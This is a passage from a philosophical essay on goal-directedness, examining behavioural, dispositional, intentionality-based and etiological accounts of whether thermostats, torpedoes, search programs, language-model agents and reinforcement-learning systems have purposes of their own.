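Bedau thinks these repairs fail because they try to explain goal-directedness by the complexity of the system. In his view, the marble has no goal because its behaviour benefits no one. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl, and people who place a marble in a bowl on various surfaces to test how stable the surfaces are. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but its behaviour is now good for someone, and it is natural to say that the marble has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. He presents such a benefit as necessary for having a goal, but not sufficient.

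He uses "good for" to mean more than "helps to keep going". When a bath drains, the flow of water sustains the whirlpool over the plughole, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. A plant does have interests in this sense, since it can be better or worse off whatever anyone thinks of it. Presumably a thermostat is more like the whirlpool, so its behaviour would have to benefit the people in the room.

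This view has difficulty with goals that are worthless or harmful. A smoker may spend half an hour looking for cigarettes that will only harm her. The torpedo that chased HMS *Biter* was no use to the navy that had dropped it. Bedau partly anticipates such cases in a note allowing that a goal need not really be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This may cover the smoker, if she thinks a cigarette would do her good, and it covers the torpedo, because the people who dropped it expected a benefit. But the torpedo then has a goal only because of what somebody believed or intended, and Nagel had wanted to explain goals without using notions such as intention.

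Tugby suggests instead accepting that the marble has a goal. Nagel already held that directive organization comes in degrees, so one could say that the marble has a little of it and a homing missile has much more. Bedau's diagnosis of what the marble lacks would then be unnecessary. Nagel himself had rejected this response because a concept that applies to almost every process does not distinguish anything. Bedau adds that the behavioural account gives faulty systems the wrong goal. Suppose that a thermostat set to 20 degrees holds the room at 26 because its sensor has drifted. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 26 degrees, so on the behavioural account that is its goal and it has not gone wrong.

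Ranking systems by their degree of plasticity and persistence may not even give the expected order. A marble in a deep bowl returns to the bottom after a violent shove, while a weak heater may fail to keep a room warm when a window is open. One could say that the heater handles more *kinds* of disturbance, but then we need a way to count kinds, and Bedau's last pendulum handles a great many.

### Goals that nothing reaches

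Also, according to the theory, anything with a goal behaves plastically and persistently. But by definition, a system is plastic only if it *reaches* the outcome. Lowell Nissen, another critic, called such theories "trial and success" theories. An observer sees falcons catch prey in many different circumstances and concludes that falcons aim to catch prey. When one falcon misses, the successes of others still show what it was trying to do.

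This doesn't help with goals that are seldom or never reached. Torpedoes with an undamped design may overshoot the ship on every run, leaving no successes from which to infer the goal. The problem is harder still when the goal-object does not exist.

People with goals are not always persistent either. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that some people pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and that when an action fails, people sometimes try another way and sometimes give up. Suppose a man looks for his umbrella for a minute, then notices a newspaper and sits down to read it. He was looking for the umbrella during that minute, although he didn't persist. A defender of the theory could reply that he would have moved a coat if it had been in his way, but this is a claim about what he would have done rather than what he did.

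Israel Scheffler considered the simplest change to the theory, dropping the requirement that the behaviour succeed. This leads to what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If the cat had caught a mouse, that would have been a reason to call catching a mouse its goal. Since it caught nothing, its crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird.

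Someone who thinks that behaviour is all there is to having a goal can't say that the cat has a definite goal and we just can't tell what it is. Tugby explains why with the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents are asleep. The baby may have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. If his goal consists in the way he behaves, and his behaviour fits all of these, nothing makes any one of them his goal.

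### What the cat would have done

Nothing came out of the mousehole, but we can ask what the cat would have done if something had. Andrew Woodfield noted in 1976 that defenders of the behavioural theory could use hypothetical behaviour in this way. Tugby agrees that this is probably their best chance, and states the proposal roughly as follows:

The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have adjusted its movements as necessary and caught a mouse if one had come out of the hole.

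The definition still contains no words like "goal" or "intention", and it allows a cat that catches nothing to have a goal. Tugby argues that it nevertheless fails, for reasons familiar from the debate about dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. Philosophers had tried to define these in terms of what would happen under certain conditions. For instance, they might say that a wire is live if and only if current would flow if a conductor touched it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but current would not flow if a conductor did.

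Similarly, suppose that at the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it some salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would lose interest and not catch the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it was not trying to catch one. Tugby notes that critics of the behavioural theory had described such cases more than ten years before Martin. In one of Nissen's cases, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

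David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by adding that the thing must keep the property responsible for its disposition for as long as the process takes. We could similarly require the cat to keep the psychological and physical properties it had while crouching. This would deal with the salmon case, because a cat that loses interest no longer has all of those properties.

It does not deal with outside interference. A pile of uranium above a certain mass has a disposition to undergo a chain reaction. If someone inserts boron rods to absorb the radiation, the pile keeps that disposition but no reaction takes place. The critic Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, usually wounding its prey instead of killing it. Tugby adds that strange shadows might be disorienting the bird. It is trying to kill, but everything it does or would do in those surroundings suggests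 that it is trying to wound.

The definition can also attribute goals to a system that it doesn't have. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream just as readily if one had appeared, but it was not crouching at the mousehole to get cream. A defender could ask which outcomes the crouching would have helped bring about. It would have done little to help the cat get cream, but might have been essential to catching a mouse. This test seems better, but it doesn't settle what the cat's goal was, because crouching there would have helped just as much to catch a vole.

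Another option is to add that the cat would have caught the mouse *if nothing had got in the way*. But it is hard to say what counts as getting in the way:

- We could list every obstacle, but the list might never end.
- We could call anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse an obstacle. The definition then says only that the cat would have caught the mouse unless something had stopped it, which is true of any cat. If missing equipment counts as an obstacle too, it is even true of a sofa.
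- We could refer to ideal conditions. But Tugby argues that we could not say which conditions are ideal for the cat without already knowing what it is trying to do.

Some philosophers now define a disposition by what a thing would do in a suitable proportion of cases. The salmon would not be a counterexample to a similar account of goals, because most owners do not turn up with salmon whenever a mouse appears. But the account would not help with the bird, which misses nearly every time, or with the cream, which the cat would nearly always go for. Tugby mentions this approach to dispositions as one of the more promising, though some have objected that it, too, is trivial. He does not claim to have proved that no definition of this kind could work.

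He also raises a more basic problem about what explains what. Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog would leave if someone opened the door, but surely *because* it is trying to get out. If so, its goal explains what it would do, and we cannot also define the goal by what it would do. The argument has less force for a torpedo, because its circuits alone explain why it would turn towards a noise. But as the decoy example showed, the circuits do not determine whether it is after ships.

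### Goals as powers

Difficulties like these led some philosophers to stop trying to define dispositions in other terms. They hold that a disposition, or power, is a real property of a thing and explains what the thing would do. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it never leaves a dry jar. Tugby proposes that having a goal may be such a power. The powers that count as goals would belong to complex systems, which can exercise them from many starting points and find ways round obstacles. Plasticity and persistence would therefore help us identify which powers are goals, but they would not be what directs a power towards an outcome.

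Explaining goals in terms of powers deals well with failure. A power is directed at its outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs, so a cat can seek prey it never catches, just as salt can be soluble without ever getting wet. Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Others regard it as a relation between properties, or as a basic fact with no further explanation. In *Teleology*, Tugby finds the basic-fact view more promising than the comparison with thought. He remarks that a person can have a belief about something without striving for it, whereas a power, once activated, works to bring about its outcome.

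Tugby admits that the theory has trouble with goals that are impossible to achieve. Amateur mathematicians spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Nobody can do this, so it is odd to say that they had a power to do it. It is also unclear how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as a goal. If the standard is low, Tugby notes, most or even all powers might qualify, including the salt's.

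Scheffler's question about the cat also remains. While it crouches, the cat presumably has the powers to catch mice, to catch birds and to lap up cream. To say what it is after, we have to say which of these powers it is exercising. Someone who believes in powers can insist that there is a true answer, which the behavioural theory did not allow, but the theory of powers gives us no new way to find it.

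Okasha also thinks the behavioural theory has failed, but he thinks the most promising idea is that a process is goal-directed if an internal representation of the goal helps to produce it. Tugby doubts that a thermostat could literally represent anything, since it has nothing like a mind. Okasha replies to this kind of worry that representations need not be conscious, and that cognitive scientists already attribute them to parts of organisms. But he accepts that it is unclear whether his account covers every process that biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog. If the processes turn out to share no such mechanism, he thinks we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind. They may be alike only in reminding people of somebody pursuing an aim.

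### Behaviour as evidence

Nagel objected to the theory that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, arguing that we cannot observe the program and so cannot base our judgements about goals on it. According to Okasha, this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Tugby similarly accepts that what a system does, and what it would do, may well be evidence of a goal, but denies that having a goal consists in these things.

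The counterexamples are much weaker objections if we treat behaviour as evidence of a goal. The marble shows that a plastic and persistent system may have no goal, and the cat shows that one stretch of behaviour can fit several, but neither shows that behaviour is uninformative. We can often choose between two possible goals by creating a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. In the early 1970s Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that swim up and down over the course of a day. Light and oxygen levels normally vary together, so we could not learn which of the two the plankton respond to by watching them in a lake. Wright held that an experimenter could find out with artificial lights. Okasha says that Wright did not get the biology quite right, but agrees that light is the main cue.

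Experiments on rats use the same idea. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson classifies the pressing as a habit, because it no longer depends on whether the rat wants the food. Before the conditioning, a rat that pressed out of habit and one that pressed to get the food could have behaved identically.

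An animal can look as if it is following a plan when it is following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey. Before setting off, they seem to study the ground, as if planning a route. Okasha reports experiments showing that the spider instead chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. This is enough to take it to its prey by the most direct route available. The experiments show that the spider can reach its prey without a plan, but they don't rule out that catching the prey is its goal.

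## Whether a machine's purposes belong only to its makers and users

An experiment might show exactly which outcome a machine's behaviour is directed at without showing that the goal is the machine's own. Many people would say that a torpedo's goal really belongs to the navy, and a route planner's to the driver.

### The user and the instrument

A man types "bus times Otley to Leeds" into a search engine. The company that runs it has already copied a vast number of web pages and indexed the words on them. Its program looks up his words in the index, scores the pages that contain them and returns a ranked list. He opens the second result, sees that the timetable is out of date, goes back and adds the year to his query.

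A man who uses a search engine to find a bus timetable is certainly looking for the timetable. Perhaps only he is looking, and he uses the engine as a birdwatcher uses binoculars to look for a nest. Nobody thinks the binoculars are looking for the nest. The man says what he wants, rejects an out-of-date timetable, and would stop if a neighbour told him when the bus left. The engine finishes when it returns a list of results, whether or not the right page is on it.

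The philosopher John Searle (1980) explained in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* why people use mental words for such devices anyway. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes too. Searle thought that nothing about the door follows from this way of speaking.

English speakers talk about search engines a little differently from other instruments. "The key opened the door" is a normal sentence, but "the binoculars looked for the nest" is not. Yet "the engine is looking for bus times" sounds fine to most people. Either they regard the engine as more than an instrument or they are using "looking for" more loosely, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

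Much more changes when the user also lets the machine choose the steps. Suppose a manager tells a language-model agent to find the signed lease for the Bristol office, then goes to lunch. Her wish for the lease explains why the agent is running, but not why it opened folder 12 before folder 7. To explain that, we have to mention something about the agent, perhaps that it had just read an email referring to folder 12. The agent's processing also determines whether it stops searching when it finds an unsigned draft. If the manager decides over lunch that she doesn't need the lease, the agent will carry on until someone tells it to stop. Unlike in the case of the man with the bus times, what happens at each step doesn't depend on what the user currently wants.

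This doesn't show that the agent has an aim, because a stored instruction might be enough to produce the same steps. But we can't conclude that it lacks one just because the task came from the manager. If she had asked a human assistant, he would have been looking for the lease, even if he didn't care about it and had never heard of it before. Something used as an instrument can also have an aim. A dog that customs officers use to find drugs is looking for something, though probably for the smell that earns it a game with a ball. To show that the agent is more like the binoculars than like the assistant or the dog, we need a further reason to think it cannot have aims of its own.

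### Three ways of being about something

Searle begins his argument by distinguishing three sentences in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In the first, a man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. In the second, he says his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The third says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The man's thirst includes a desire to drink, so it is about something, whatever anyone says about him. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and others call it original. The lawn has no such state. The man speaks as if it were thirsty because it is in a condition in which he would be. Searle stresses that this as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality at all. The French sentence literally means something, so its intentionality is real. But that intentionality is derived, since the sentence means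 what it does only because French speakers use it to express what they think. The same sounds could have meant something else or nothing.

Searle thinks anyone who rejects the difference between the man and the lawn will have to find minds everywhere. A dropped stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule about how fast to fall. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with a "decision making ability", and asks whether anyone believes it decides things as a brain does.

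A route planner seems to combine the second and third cases. The word "York" on its screen is about York in the derived way, as the word on a paper map is. But "the planner is looking for York" would be as-if on Searle's account, like his own example of a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature. This is a difficulty for people who say that machines look for things in a derived sense, because a sign can have derived intentionality without seeking what it is about. A shopping list with "eggs" on it is about eggs but isn't looking for any. To defend derived seeking, they would have to identify something that a machine has and a list lacks, presumably that the machine also carries out the task. Searle would say that even then only the user is seeking anything.

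### An argument from assigned symbols

Searle mostly wrote about understanding and not about looking for things, but his view supports the following argument:

1. Looking for something requires a state with content, that is, a state that is about the thing sought.
2. The symbols in a program have content only because people assign it to them.
3. Therefore a machine that runs a program does not, just by running it, look for anything.

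The argument needs a further premise, that content assigned by other people is not enough for looking. The shopping list example makes this plausible, but a shopping list doesn't do anything. One could hold that assigned content is enough when the symbol also controls what the machine does, as the destination's number controls when a route planner stops. Searle's defenders can reply that the planner would run in exactly the same way if its numbers stood for stages in a chemical synthesis, so what the numbers stand for apparently makes no difference to the run.

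Searle said that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running the right program could be enough. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he explains that programs are defined by their form alone, while minds have content.

His best-known support for the second premise is the Chinese Room. He imagined himself in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in a story about a man in a restaurant, along with some questions about it. He follows the rules and sends back symbols that are as good as a native speaker's answers, yet he understands none of them. The people outside might think he is searching the story for what the man ate, but as far as he is concerned, he is looking for the next symbol he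 needs to follow the rules.

Some of Searle's critics replied that he is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, the system couldn't either. This inference doesn't always hold, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart can weigh 300 grams, though he weighs far more. But Searle was right that his critics needed to give a reason to believe that the system understands, other than that its answers are good.

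A second reply matters more for machines that search. In this reply, the computer controls a robot with a camera and legs, so its symbols depend on what is in front of the robot and affect where it goes. Searle imagined himself inside the robot as well. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program. People who give this reply claim that if a symbol regularly appears when there is a door ahead and makes the robot turn towards it, the symbol is about doors for the robot. Their claim is compatible with what Searle's thought experiment shows, which is that a person could do the robot's processing without learning what the symbols are about.

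### What people assign and what they don't

Searle later went further and argued that even the symbols depend on an observer. If we open a computer, we find only electrical states that we can treat as 1s and 0s, so Searle concluded that whether something is a computer also depends on an observer. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, argues that observers have little to do with it, since a computer keeps computing when nobody is watching or thinking about it. Whether something computes depends instead on its designers' earlier decision about which voltage would count as 1. Preston compares this with money. Whether a piece of paper is currency has an objective answer, but only because a bank once gave paper of that kind its status. So machines literally compute, but this is not a fact of natural science.

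A small circuit that could be used in a goal test shows how much depends on the designers' choice. It compares two inputs and outputs a high voltage if they match.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If high counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
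| low, low | high | 0, 0 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 0 |

The circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are the same if high counts as 1, and when they are different if high counts as 0. Nothing in the wiring makes either description the right one, and in that respect Searle and Preston seem to be correct.

But suppose a high output voltage switches the machine off. The machine will then stop when the inputs match, however anyone labels the voltages. The argument's second premise is therefore plausible as a claim about what the symbols mean to us. It is less plausible if a state can be about something partly because of what it responds to and what it does, which is roughly what Newell and Simon had proposed.

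### The coin machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett accepted that the states of simple machines get their meaning from people. He denied that this makes them different from us.

His example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state that we can treat as meaning it has received one. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, and we call that a mistake. Physically, the machine responds to such slugs just as reliably as to quarters, so the slug counts as a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters, and not quarters or slugs.

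Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. For years Panama had a coin, the quarter-balboa, that American mints struck from the same stock as quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not tell the two apart. If a local drinks company has chosen the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake coin, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett would say that the state means nothing there until somebody finds a use for it.

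The same could happen to a torpedo. The one that chased HMS *Biter* was making a mistake because the Allies had dropped it. If the German navy had captured it and dropped it in the same place, the same turns towards the carrier would have been a success.

Searle could agree with all of this. Dennett then asks us to imagine someone who wants to live in the 25th century and has herself put to sleep until 2401. She needs a giant robot to carry her sleeping capsule and protect it. The robot must seek energy, avoid dangers and compete or cooperate with other robots, and because she will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans. Some of its projects may last a century, and another robot might persuade it to give up protecting her. If no artefact has more than derived intentionality, this robot never really looks for energy. But Richard Dawkins had described human beings as survival machines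 for their genes. On that description, we are related to our genes much as the robot is to the sleeper, so if the robot's aims are merely derived because of what it is for, ours are too.

Dennett accepted this conclusion. He held that human intentionality is real and that it derives from natural selection, a process that represents nothing. He also accepted that what a creature means is therefore sometimes indeterminate. In one of his examples, a tribe has a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry and would call acetylene "glug" as well. Dennett used the example to discuss the meaning of the word, but it also applies to searches. If a man from the tribe looks for glug and comes back with acetylene, then on Dennett's view there may be no answer to whether he found what he was looking for. Dennett's opponents think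 there must be an answer, even if nobody can discover it.

One of several replies from Searle's side is that Dennett uses "derived" for two different relations. French speakers give a sentence its meaning by using it to express thoughts they already have. Natural selection has no thoughts to express, as Dennett himself insisted. It helped to cause brains that produce thirst, but causing something is not the same as giving it a meaning. For example, parents cause their children to exist, but the children's thoughts are still their own.

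Another answer is that a new owner can change what the coin machine's state means by finding a new use for the machine, but nobody can change what a thirsty man wants in that way. Dennett could reply that a change of use takes much longer in biology. A bone in the panda's wrist became a kind of thumb, and an inherited signal could similarly come to mean something new to an animal's descendants. That seems possible, but a change in the man's descendants would not alter what he himself wants.

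Searle can also point out that his argument never depended on who built the machine. He allowed that an artefact with the right causal powers could think, so he would deny the robot an aim if it did nothing except run a program, but not just because somebody made it to protect her. Dennett's story is a strong objection to people who say that a machine can't have its own purposes because it was made for ours, but a weaker one to Searle.

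The story also doesn't show that any existing machine has aims. If Dennett is right, a person and a drinks machine differ only in degree, but by an enormous amount. Much also depends on whether selection can give a state a meaning or a goal, as etiological accounts claim.

### Does a mechanical explanation leave room for a purpose?

Richard Taylor complained that talk of purpose is superfluous because ordinary causes already explain what a torpedo does. His complaint suggests a more direct reason for denying that machines have purposes. Malcolm (1968) developed an argument of this kind about human beings in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*.

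The wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. The everyday explanation is that he wants his hat and believes he has to climb the ladder to reach it. Suppose scientists had a complete theory of the nervous system, with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure *S* is in neural state *q*, it makes movement *m*". They could explain every movement of his arms and legs without mentioning the hat or what he wanted.

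Malcolm first argued that neural laws could not be the deeper basis of the everyday explanation. Observation could refute a neural law, but not the principle behind the everyday explanation. Suppose a man is said to be set on getting his hat and to believe that he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing stands in his way, not even a fear of heights. If he doesn't climb, we conclude that he was not set on getting the hat. The principle holds because of what the words mean, so its truth can't depend on how nerves happen to work.

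Nevertheless, Malcolm thought the two explanations compete when we apply them to the same climb. If the neural states were sufficient for the movements, the man would have gone up the ladder in the same way even if he had not wanted his hat. It would then be false that he climbed because he wanted it. Malcolm compared this with a man who turns a doorknob at the moment when a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. He may think he opened the door, but his turning the knob did not cause it to open.

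If a complete mechanical explanation of something's movements rules out its having purposes, then torpedoes and programs have none, since we already have such explanations for them. People would have none either if neuroscientists ever completed a mechanical theory of human movement. Malcolm saw this, and added that nobody could then assert that the theory was true, because asserting something is an intentional act. So the argument distinguishes machines from people only if human movements have no complete physical explanation.

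The usual reply is that the two explanations answer different questions. Malcolm quotes A. I. Melden, who held that causes in the nervous system explain bodily movements while reasons explain actions, and that neither is relevant to the other. Malcolm granted that the explanations use different concepts, but he thought they could still conflict when applied to the same climb.

Computers show more clearly why the two explanations need not conflict. In the small route-finding example, A\* took place B before place A because B's total of 5 was less than A's 6. An engineer could explain the same step completely in terms of voltages. If B's total had been 7, the voltages would have been different and the program would have taken A, so Malcolm's reasoning wrongly implies that it would have taken B whatever the totals were. Both explanations are true, and neither makes the other redundant. Similarly,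 if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state and he would have stayed on the ground.

Malcolm rejected the idea that an intention *is* a neural state, because he could make no sense of discovering where in the brain an intention is. The reply depends only on the weaker assumption that the man could not have lost his intention while everything in his brain stayed the same.

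Malcolm gave another example that seems to help his case. A boy runs after a ball, and we learn that a technician has been controlling his nervous system, so surely the boy was not really chasing the ball. We could test for the difference by rolling the ball somewhere else, though Malcolm supposed that an observer could not detect it. A boy who was chasing the ball would turn, while one whose legs obeyed a fixed program would run on. If the technician watched the ball and steered the boy after it, the boy would also turn, but then it would be natural to say that the technician was after the ball. A homing torpedo falls between these cases because it turns with its target, but nobody steers it after launch.

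In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not proved the two explanations incompatible, and hoped that someone would convincingly defend the opposite view. The example of A\* partly provides such a defence, because it shows that a complete mechanical explanation is compatible with a purpose. But it does not show that the program itself has a purpose, since the only aim we found behind its comparisons was the programmer's.

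### Is a machine's search literally a search?

People who say that a program searches may not mean that it does what a person does. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold that psychological verbs apply only to whole living creatures. On their view, a woman can look for her keys, but nothing her brain could do would count as looking for them, because we apply the verb based on what whole creatures do, such as lifting cushions and asking the neighbours. The same reasoning applies to torpedoes and programs.

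Ordinary speech is less strict than this. People say that a university is looking for a new librarian and mean it literally, although a university is not a living creature. Bennett and Hacker could answer that certain people at the university are doing the looking. But they could say the same about the manager and her agent, which would bring us back to what happens when people hand over the choice of steps.

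Carrie Figdor, by contrast, reads such verbs literally when scientists extend them to non-humans, taking them to refer to the same capacities as in people. If we apply her approach to "search", we have to ask whether people and programs share the capacity it refers to. According to Searle, Newell and Simon claimed in 1963 that their programs had exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings. If a person solving a puzzle tries a move, tests the result, goes back and tries another, and a program does the same, it seems reasonable to use one word for both.

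Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, applies a literal reading to machines. He argues that we distinguish a robot's raising its arm from its arm's merely going up, for example because a technician lifted it, just as we do with people. He also thinks that computers do things under one description and not another. When he gives the print command, his computer initialises the printer. The printer stands to the east, so the computer also sends signals east, but it isn't trying to do that, because it would still initialise the printer if he moved the printer to the west.

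This seems to be what distinguishes Lois Lane's search for Superman from a search for Clark Kent. But the computer would send the same signals down the cable if the printer were switched off, which Hauser says often happens. The test doesn't explain why the computer would then be failing to initialise a printer rather than succeeding in sending signals down a cable. Hauser answers that the program is for initialising the printer, but it is hard to see what makes that true apart from the programmer's purpose.

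Hauser is more persuasive about Searle's fear that minds will turn up everywhere. Searle's example was water "ingeniously seeking" the easiest way downhill. Hauser replies that we can take some statements about machines literally without taking all of them that way. "The computer recognised the print command" seems literal enough, while "it erased my files because it hates me" is obviously a figure of speech, because the computer behaves very little as if it hated anyone. The philosopher Gunderson accepted that programmed machines act but denied that their actions show that they have minds. On his view, someone could say that a machine literally searches and still hold that nothing about the search is mental.

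"Search" in computing could be a metaphor, a separate technical sense, or an extension of the ordinary one. It can hardly still be a metaphor, because someone who proves that breadth-first search finds a route whenever there is one is not speaking figuratively. Searle himself expected that metaphors about machines would die and leave new literal meanings behind. If that has happened, "search" now has a technical sense of its own, and it is not surprising that a program searches in that sense without looking for anything.

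Using a word in two separate senses at once usually sounds like a joke, as in "She arrived in a taxi and a rage." "The clerk and the program both searched the register for duplicate names" sounds normal, which suggests that one broad sense of "search" covers both. Hauser also points out that, by Searle's own principle, anyone who claims that a word is ambiguous has to show it. The history of "compute" may be a useful parallel. Preston describes how the concept first applied to people and now applies to machines, and says that applying it to natural systems would extend it again. He sees nothing wrong with that, but thinks that we would be extending the concept because of similarities, and shouldn't claim to have discovered the same activity in nature.

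"Search" also seems best described as an extension, at least in sentences about searching a list or a map. But the broad sense requires only that something go through a set of items and check them, which a clerk and a program can both do. "Look for" has no such definition in the textbooks, so anyone who says the program is looking for duplicates is relying on the ordinary sense of the words. Suppose the clerk happens to find the only duplicate and goes home, leaving the program running. The program is still searching the register, even though the clerk has stopped looking.

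## Goals that come from selection, training or staying alive

Whoever wrote the program that checks the register gave it each of its steps because the step would help to find duplicates. In the early 1970s Larry Wright, who gave the example of the plankton, proposed that this kind of "because" is what makes behaviour goal-directed. He adapted the idea from Charles Taylor (a different philosopher from Richard Taylor, who had criticised the cyberneticians). Charles Taylor had held, roughly, that goal-directed behaviour occurs because the goal requires it. But a woman can start looking for her keys in the bedroom or in the car, and finding them requires neither in particular. Wright's version is looser:

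A system does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

This account is etiological, meaning that it identifies a behaviour's goal from how the behaviour came about. A marble in a bowl meets the first condition, since rolling downhill tends to take it to the bottom. It does not seem to meet the second. The marble would roll just as readily into a dent halfway down the side, so the fact that rolling leads to the bottom does not explain why it rolls.

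A simple heating program might have a single rule, which turns the boiler on when the reading falls below 20 degrees. The boiler goes on in the cold because a programmer wrote the rule, and she wrote it because it would warm the room, so the program meets both conditions. If a thermostat's sensor has drifted and it holds the room at 26 degrees, its goal on Wright's account is still 20, and not 26 as the behavioural theory implied, because somebody chose the rule to keep the room at 20.

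However, the rule is there only because the programmer foresaw what it would do. Once she has written the program, whether its rule warms anything has no effect on it. If an electrician connected the program to a fan by mistake, it would switch on the fan every cold night for years. Someone who thinks that machines have only their makers' aims could therefore accept Wright's account of the thermostat without changing his mind.

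When a network learns from rewards, the effects of its own behaviour change what it does later, and nobody has to foresee which behaviour will work. This makes training the most promising source of goals that belong to the machine.

### Two difficulties for the account

Patrick Butlin, in a paper in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), recalls Christopher Boorse's objection to Wright's similar theory of functions. A gas hose leaks, and the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak continues because it poisons people, but nobody would say that it is there in order to poison them. Butlin's response follows Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that give things functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for one general formula. Shea chooses these processes on the grounds that they are how nature builds complex systems that reliably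 produce particular outcomes. This excludes the leak, but partly just because the process that sustains it is not on Shea's list.

The other difficulty is that a thing can have the right workings without the required history. Suppose lightning strikes a computer and leaves on its blank disk the exact numbers that make up an existing trained network. The two networks would make the same moves in every game, but on an etiological account only the trained one would be trying to win. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks the replica would not be an agent at first.

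This is harder to accept if the replica is of the woman who has lost her keys. She appears in the sitting room and lifts the cushions. She seems to remember putting the keys down, and would stop if a set like the one she has in mind turned up. Surely she is looking for her keys, even though she has never owned any, since people can look for things that do not exist. A defender of Wright could say that we judge by signs that in practice always come with a history, because chance replicas never occur. That may explain why we judge as we do, but it doesn't show that we are wrong.

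Ordinary copies do not raise this problem. If a company puts the same trained network on thousands of machines, the numbers in each copy are still there because training produced them, so each copy inherits the training history.

### How rewards change behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward over time. Suppose a character in a game stands at a fork. The left path leads to a gem worth 1 point, and taking it ends the game. The right path earns no points itself, but it leads to a chest worth 10 points when opened.

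In the method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate, for each choice, of the total reward that will follow. After each move it calculates an error:

error = R + γ × (best estimate at the new place) − (estimate for the move just made)

R is the reward the program has just received, and γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for a little less. We can set γ to 0.9 and have the program correct its estimate by half the error each time. All estimates start at zero, and the program chooses at random at first. If it goes right and opens the chest in three games, its estimates change as follows.

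| After game | Going right | Opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In the first game, only the estimate for the chest rises. In the second, going right takes the program to a place with an estimate of 5, so the error for going right is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate rises by half of that, to 2.25. The move that made the chest reachable now gets some of the credit for it. With more games, the estimates approach 10 for the chest and 9 for going right, compared with 1 for the gem.

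The program now goes right because going right leads to the chest. If the chest had been empty, the estimate would have stayed at zero and the program would have gone to the gem instead. This meets both of Wright's conditions, and the programmer didn't need to know where the chest was. Butlin discusses a much larger system from 2015 that combined Q-learning with a neural network. It took the screen as input and the game score as reward, and it reached human-level scores on Atari games.

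### Butlin's argument

In supervised learning, by contrast, the program receives the right answer for each example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with labels and adjusting its connections. After training, pictures of pandas produced internal patterns that led to the answer "panda".

AlexNet is a problem for an earlier theory by Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and has learned this partly because the state indicates something outside the system. His theory fits a bird that learns to eat red pellets. It excludes ordinary thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, because neither learned its response. AlexNet did learn, but as Butlin points out, it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.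 Its function is to classify pictures, just as a heart's function is to pump blood.

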